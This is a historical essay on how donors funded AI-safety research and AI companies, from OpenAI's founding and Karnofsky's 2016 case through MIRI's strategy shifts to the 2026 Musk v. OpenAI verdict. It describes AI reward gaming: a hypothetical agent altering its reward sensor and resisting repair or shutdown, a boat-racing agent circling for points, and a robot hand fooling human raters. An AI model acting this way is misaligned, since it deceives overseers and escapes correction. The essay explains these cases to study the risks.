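OpenAI's founders argued that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous harm, and that nobody could say when it would arrive. When it did, they wanted one of the leading laboratories to be free to put everyone's benefit before its own profit. A charity that only wrote papers could only advise such a laboratory. OpenAI also planned to publish its research and share its patents so that no single company would control the technology. Musk and Altman said in interviews that the best protection against a bad AI was for many people to have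 AI.

OpenAI's plan revived much of Yudkowsky's plan from 2000, which was for the right people to build the machine first, and it would cost about what he had guessed for the full project. The institute had since moved away from that plan because it seemed too dangerous. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the institute's circle, objected to OpenAI's version within days. He argued that if AI is dangerous unless its builders are careful, publishing the designs gives them to careless builders too.

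The disagreement is about which danger is greater. Sharing the technology makes some sense if the main worry is that a company or government will misuse an AI that obeys it, because sharing spreads power. But having many AIs is no protection if the main worry is that nobody can control them. OpenAI's funders could accept Bostrom's view of the stakes and still reject his reasons for caution.

### Karnofsky makes the case

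Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much useful work people can do on a problem). Karnofsky applied all three criteria to AI in his May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He planned to put more into AI that year than into any other cause, mostly in senior staff's time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make.

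Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, based importance on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI could qualify in three ways. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing a world-changing technology. It might do most of the world's existing full-time jobs, or jobs that earned more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or it might itself be a world-changing technology, such as an extremely powerful surveillance system. None of these requires a machine that is good at everything. In 2012 Karnofsky had objected that specialised programs would probably transform the world before AGI arrived, but the new definition made that possibility part of the case.

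He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. In the survey he trusted most, experts gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the average was 2034, but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with three friends who worked in AI, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He admitted that they were all fairly junior and not a representative sample, and readers had no way to check what they had told him.

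A 10% chance of transformative AI was enough to persuade Open Philanthropy because the stakes were so large. It had considered American policy reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That chance is as important as a reform worth $300 billion a year if the difference between a good and a bad outcome is worth $3 trillion a year, about 4% of the world's output in 2016. An industrial revolution changes far more than that. The comparison measures only the size of the problem, not whether a donor can do anything about it.

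Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world on the whole, but he saw two dangers that might be global. The first was misuse, in which authoritarian governments or terrorists could use AI to gain enormous power. The second was accidents, in which a capable AI pursues a badly specified goal or fails to notice that its circumstances have changed. He worried less about unemployment because it would probably develop gradually and others were already studying it.

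He explained accidents with an example from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible:

1. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games receives the game's score as its reward, so it learns to play well.
2. A future program might act in the real world, with a sensor that reports how much reward it has earned.
3. If it learned enough about the world, it could discover that altering the sensor to show the maximum was easier than doing its job.
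4. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching it off.

The program has found a correct solution to the problem as its programmers set it. It might also have passed every test, because it could discover the trick only after learning a great deal and gaining access to the real world. In 2004, Yudkowsky had described an AI obsessed with its reward button. Karnofsky's version starts from a program that already existed, so an AI researcher could look for the fault and try to design a learning method without it.

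### Was anyone else doing it, and could it be done?

Many companies were making AI more capable, but Karnofsky found few people working on its long-term dangers, and few of them had much experience in mainstream AI research. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and Bostrom's institute was of similar size. The only large private donor Karnofsky knew of was Musk, who was now concentrating on OpenAI.

Karnofsky had doubted for years that anyone could do useful work so early. He now gave less weight to his old argument that future AI would be too different from existing systems. He reasoned that transformative AI might well resemble those systems if it came within 20 years, and that early work mattered most in that case. His technical friends had also shown him problems that researchers could start on at once, such as how to make a program's reasoning understandable or help it recognise an unfamiliar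 situation. In June 2016 the three friends and other researchers published a list of such problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Karnofsky added to his post.

Karnofsky thought that even if all that research proved useless, it would train people who could do better work later. This repeats Bostrom's argument for building capacity and has the same weakness, that no result could count against it. Karnofsky partly addressed this by insisting that the field would grow best if its members did good and plausibly useful work in the meantime.

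To test his views, he asked to speak with 35 AI researchers he didn't know well, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. He found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most of the researchers he spoke to seemed broadly supportive.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Most of the 25 had never spent much time on the question, and researchers have reason to be polite to a foundation that is planning grants in their field. A few prominent people he suspected were sceptical had refused to talk. If he met two strong sceptics and all ten of the missing researchers were sceptics too, the share of sceptics would rise from 8% to 34%. Even then, most would not have dismissed the subject, a much better reception than the Singularity Institute was used to.

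Karnofsky ended with his own list of reasons to doubt the decision:

- His forecast might be wrong, and he couldn't publish everything behind it.
- He might be in an echo chamber, with friends and advisers who reinforced one another's views.
- Publicity might produce more frightening and inaccurate news stories, which could lead to harmful regulation.
- Companies and other donors might do all the useful work anyway.
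- It might be futile to plan for a distant and poorly understood danger.
- Serious accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent.

Few charities publish such a list of doubts about their own priorities, and this one would have helped smaller donors decide where to give. A donor who shared only the last doubt could still fund work on misuse, but one convinced that planning was futile should have kept giving to GiveWell's top charities.

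### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky described his change from sceptic to advocate in two documents published in September 2016, the summary *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His view of experts changed the most. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has people who truly understand it. He thought that if such people ignored MIRI, they probably had good reasons, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of those reasons.

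Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking foolish, but they didn't seem to have strong counterarguments. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication, thought it a clearer version of what MIRI had always said, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed publicly that giving machines the right values was a problem. Many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field. None of the critics he read used his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that researchers weren't holding back counterarguments.

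He concluded that no established field had expertise in the dangers of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky had believed that experts silently rejected MIRI's arguments, and he counted their silence as evidence against the danger. Learning that they had never considered the arguments corrected this mistake, but it added little evidence that the danger is real. He still had to judge the arguments themselves. Progress in AI was better evidence because it concerned the machines. Reinforcement learning made him think that effective agents might be easier to build than effective tools, and deep learning made him think that people might find it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. In 2012, he had expected the opposite on both points.

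Some of his views hardly changed. He had accepted since 2007 that AI might transform society and that powerful AI wouldn't necessarily be friendly. He still thought the tool approach had some potential and still rejected appeals to tiny probabilities, though he now believed that MIRI's staff seldom made them. He also still thought that people do better when they can test and correct their ideas, and that many advocates underrated this. He considered GiveWell's proven charities a highly defensible choice for donors with little time to investigate.

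He was also still unconvinced by MIRI's research, although he thought the organization was better run. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its technical work. The same year, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, its biggest grant in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That was more than four times what MIRI raised in 2014. Most of the new money went to professors, even though they had taken up the question later.

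### The researchers who disagreed

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might matter in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. Amodei had worked in Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, so people who had seen much the same technology disagreed.

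Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some kinds of AI, but he couldn't find a systematic argument for such long delays, and the surveys suggested many experts disagreed. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. His comparison depends on companies trying to build human-level AI, and several were.

The best answer to Ng's practical point came from an experiment. In December 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The program was rewarded for its score, and it found that it could score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race, even though the boat kept catching fire and crashing. Nobody was in danger, but researchers could see the gap between a goal and its measurement in an existing program, so they had a problem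 to work on whether or not Ng was right about the date.

Other critics thought advocates were projecting human vices onto machines. In "The Myth of AI", an online discussion of Bostrom's book, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that they imagined an intelligent machine would have the psychology of a dominant male. Russell answered that many such criticisms missed the argument, since an AI could do harm by faithfully pursuing a badly chosen goal, without having any emotions. Open Philanthropy agreed with Russell. Pinker's objection is fair against films about robot uprisings, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument.

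Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the claim that experts were worried. In 2016 he asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, and 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. He concluded that most experts placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

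Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that a person can expect superintelligence in 30 or 50 years and still want to prepare for it, and that Bostrom had never claimed it was close. Etzioni's question also allowed only one answer, so a fellow who, like Karnofsky, thought there was a 10% chance within 20 years would have ticked "more than 25 years", as most respondents did. The survey does show that a quarter of the respondents rejected the premise, which might have surprised donors who had read only the open letter.

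Etzioni had also argued in 2014 that intelligence and autonomy are different, and that a calculator doesn't start making its own calculations. This is close to Karnofsky's 2012 argument about tools. Reinforcement learning weakened both arguments, because a program trained that way learns to act.

Ben Garfinkel of Bostrom's institute thought AI was an excellent cause, but he later criticized the classic arguments as having received too little scrutiny for the money they attracted. Apart from *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, he found very little writing on how an AI accident could destroy humanity's future, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Karnofsky had been impressed by how weak the published objections to Bostrom were. But if hardly anyone had studied the argument closely, he should have expected weak objections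 whether Bostrom was right or wrong.

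## Did the funding reduce the danger or add to it?

Early donors helped build a research field that now employs about a thousand people. Some of these donors also put money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the AI systems that the field's researchers worry about. Grant records, company announcements and published papers show fairly well where the money went. Whether the funding reduced the danger or added to it depends mostly on what would have happened without the money, which these sources do not show.

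### How much the field grew

In 2011 Tallinn knew of only two to five research groups that cared about AGI safety. According to an estimate from September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 more on policy, law and campaigning. In a similar count in 2022, the figures were 300 and 100. The number of technical researchers grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025.

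These figures are rough. They leave out academics who do AI safety work without calling it that, and they count Apart Research twice. A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical people, not the 10 in the estimate. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people should be counted. Errors of this size don't change the overall trend of rapid growth.

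Early donors paid directly for part of the field. Open Philanthropy helped start the Berkeley centre, and Tallinn co-founded both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). But the technical field grew slowly until about 2020, and policy work sped up around 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, all created in 2023 or 2024, account for 135 of the people in the estimate. Governments would probably have hired some of them even if nobody had funded the Singularity Institute, though they might have found fewer experienced people.

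### From a research grant to ChatGPT

One line of work connects the early grants to products that millions of people use. The computer scientist Paul Christiano received support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Dario Amodei and others, acknowledges the grant.

The paper described five ways a learning program might cause accidents and suggested experiments on each. For example, researchers could try to build a speech recogniser that knows when it is likely to be wrong, because existing ones were usually overconfident about noisy or accented speech. Christiano and his co-authors contrasted this approach with MIRI's more philosophical work. They praised engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but warned that such proofs were often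 not feasible for modern machine learning.

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked on teaching a program a goal that nobody can write down. They cited Bostrom's book and the 2016 list of problems among their reasons. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A program acts in a simulated world and tries to earn as much reward as possible, as estimated by a separate "reward predictor".
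2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. The reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices.

If the predictor gives clip A a total reward of a and clip B a total of b, it expects the person to choose A with this probability:

e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Here e is about 2.718. If a is 3 and b is 1, the probability is 88%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 84%.

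A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, so the method dealt, on a very small scale, with Yudkowsky's problem that human wishes are too complicated to list. But it could also reward behaviour that only looked right to the person judging it, a weakness Yudkowsky would have recognised. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it.

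OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. It then trained ChatGPT with the method, and other companies adopted similar training. The research counts as both reducing the danger and adding to it, because the method made models more likely to do what users asked and less likely to produce abuse, but also much easier to sell.

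It is uncertain how much the grant contributed to this. It supported the 2016 list of problems, while the 2017 experiments came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues cited at least ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, so somebody else would probably have scaled up the idea eventually. Musk's money may have helped this happen sooner, and may also have helped put people who worried about AI in charge of the work.

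A second line of influence leads to safety testing. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), DeepMind researchers turned several of the listed problems into simple computer games on a grid. In one, a program has to reach a goal but can push a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. The visible reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but a hidden score accounts for the damage. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests where that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this because neither program had a way to detect the difference.

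Researchers wouldn't test a current model with a box on a grid. But Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and its testing team became METR, which now tests the leading models. The early work is thus connected to current testing through a person rather than a method, which is roughly how Bostrom had expected early spending on people to help.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

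MIRI, the oldest recipient of this money, achieved much less with its main research. In 2017 it began looking for a new way to build AI whose reasoning people could understand, without the training methods behind modern systems. It kept most of the work secret, partly because it feared that a useful result might also help someone build dangerous AI.

MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, because the subject was too difficult, or because the theory itself was flawed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research. MIRI had also published mathematical work, including a theory of how a program should reason when none of its hypotheses about the world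 is true, but it did not claim that this work was close to making an AGI safe.

MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year. It reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 69% of the gifts, four years after it expressed strong reservations about MIRI's technical work.

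An organisation that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate its own failure, so the verdict is believable. The verdict supports Karnofsky's earlier doubts about theory that nobody can test along the way. It doesn't show that the research was a bad bet in 2017, since most ambitious research fails. But because of the secrecy, outsiders could learn little from the failure, and donors could not judge whether a different team would have done better.

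MIRI was more pessimistic in its next strategy update, in January 2024. It thought it very unlikely that researchers anywhere would learn to control superhuman AI in time to prevent human extinction, so it made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards such machines or, if they weren't ready to do that, to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI admitted that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan was worse.

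Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further. They believed people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting the technical problem. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change of strategy. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

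By December 2024, MIRI was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research (MIRI, 2024). It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024), and it was hiring writers and researchers on international agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's position was now close to Bill Joy's 2000 proposal to give up the technology, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had considered too hard to enforce.

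MIRI's judgement of its own research is good evidence, but its judgement of other people's is much more open to dispute. It considers most current safety work irrelevant because that work doesn't address machines far smarter than people. Researchers who study existing models answer that they can at least see whether their methods work.

### The money that went to AI companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and met Thiel, one of its first investors, through a Singularity Institute event. Thiel invested through Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that exists to earn a return, so he needed no safety argument. Tallinn and Musk also invested. Tallinn has said that he wanted a voice on safety inside the company, and Musk said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

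According to Kahn, investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry about superhuman AI. If so, the investment led him to become a safety donor. But in 2010, the year DeepMind opened, Tallinn had already written for the Singularity Institute's appeal about machines taking over from humans, so his concern probably came before the investment.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk and Altman then started OpenAI. Kahn describes it as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and lists Tallinn among its early backers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, a large sum compared with the $38 million Musk says he donated. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which it could influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Amodei and Christiano,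 two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 showed that OpenAI's directors could have the legal power to control the company without the practical power to use it. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, but the directors included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. The board had not accused him of neglecting safety, so this was not a direct test of Open Philanthropy's plan.

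By then several OpenAI researchers, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. A year later the company received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was another donor to AI safety, and he went to prison after the exchange collapsed.

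The investors now see these decisions differently. In 2023 Tallinn told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic also spread the technology. He has since funded efforts to restrict AI. Thiel turned against the cause and now argues that fear of technologies such as AI could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

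Tallinn has also paid for safety work at a company he partly owns. He gave Faculty, a London AI firm, cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 at the time, while his investment company held almost 9% of Faculty's shares. The money funded research on making today's AI fair and understandable, which he thought might also help with machines smarter than people. Such gifts could both serve the public and raise the value of his shares, so it is hard for outsiders to judge his motives.

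### Did the investors speed up AI?

The case against the investors is strongest for the early years, because in 2010 few people would fund a company whose declared goal was AGI. DeepMind's success gave others a model and gave Musk a reason to back a rival, OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT and drew the whole industry into competition. People worried about AI danger helped fund both companies, and each new company was founded partly in response to the one before it.

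Much of the progress in AI, however, did not depend on these donors. The 2012 result that convinced many researchers of deep learning's power came from the University of Toronto, and Google researchers invented the network design behind modern language models in 2017. Google, Facebook and Baidu could have built advanced AI with their own money. DeepMind might also have found other investors, though perhaps later and on worse terms.

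Nobody can know how the 2010s would have gone without the funding, but we can calculate how much extra safety research would make up for AGI arriving sooner. Suppose the amount of technical safety research keeps growing by 21% a year. The latest year's work is then about 17% of all the work ever done. If investors made AGI arrive a year sooner, that year of work would be lost, and the early funding would need to have made the field about 21% larger throughout to replace it.

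| How much sooner AGI arrives | How much larger the early money must have made the field |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 years | 1.8 times |
| 5 years | 2.6 times |
| 10 years | 6.7 times |

Donors plausibly met the requirement for one year, because they paid for most of the field when it was small. It is much less plausible that they met it for ten years. The table treats every year of work as equally useful, which makes the funding look better than it should, since researchers can usually learn more when they have advanced systems to study. It also assumes that safety research makes AI safer, but MIRI doubts that most of it does.

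On this evidence, the grants for research look better than the investments. A grant to a Berkeley professor did little to hasten AGI, whereas money for DeepMind or Anthropic helped a company build more capable machines. Such an investment could reduce the danger only if it also changed how that company or its competitors behaved. Some of the investments may have had that effect. Safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were working together by 2017, and Legg co-wrote the paper on human preferences. But restraint by these companies is much harder to document than the systems they built.

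### What *Musk v. OpenAI* settled

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether donors had funded a charity and got a business instead. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning his $38 million in gifts into an $800 billion company that had abandoned its mission. The three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late.

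Musk had three years to bring his claim of breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Because the jurors agreed with OpenAI about the dates, they did not have to decide whether it had broken its founding promises.

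The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

At trial, Musk said he left OpenAI after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and refused him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman said he had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Musk's lawyer also produced a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. In both accounts, the founders of a charity meant to benefit everyone were soon fighting over who would control it.

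An expert witness for Musk also estimated at the trial that Musk's gifts accounted for $134 billion of OpenAI's value, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave. The jury returned its verdict an hour into the expert's testimony, so the court never ruled on the figure. Because the estimate covers only the company's value, it doesn't show whether the gifts made the world safer.

Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reported in October that the case's competition claims were still pending, the judge had appointed a mediator, and Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal immediately. He had not yet filed an appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported that another suit by his companies will go to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, but it concerns competition among chatbots.

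A nonprofit's promises are hard for donors to enforce, and a donor who suspects a breach should not wait years to act. OpenAI's nonprofit still owns about a quarter of the company, but how much it can give to AI safety depends on the company's commercial success, which is not what the first donors were promised.

### The harms that advocates had expected

In 2016 Karnofsky worried that publicity might lead to frightening, inaccurate news stories and then to harmful regulation. Frightening stories did appear, some of them written by advocates. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI was surprised by how reasonably the public and policymakers responded. That year the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement saying that preventing extinction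 from AI should be a global priority. Senator Chuck Schumer also opened a meeting on AI that year by asking guests how likely they thought doom was.

Governments have regulated AI less than Karnofsky might have feared. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, but much of it concerns uses such as hiring and policing. The same year, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. MIRI now wants governments to impose far stricter limits than either measure contained.

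Advocates also foresaw that their own work might speed up dangerous AI. For this reason, the Singularity Institute was wary of selling AI products, and MIRI later kept its research secret. These precautions guarded against leaks of technical knowledge, but the advocates' clearest links to the AI companies were introductions and investments. In 2011 Amodei warned Tallinn that trying to prevent the danger might bring it about. Ten years later Amodei was running an AI company, and Tallinn was one of its main investors.
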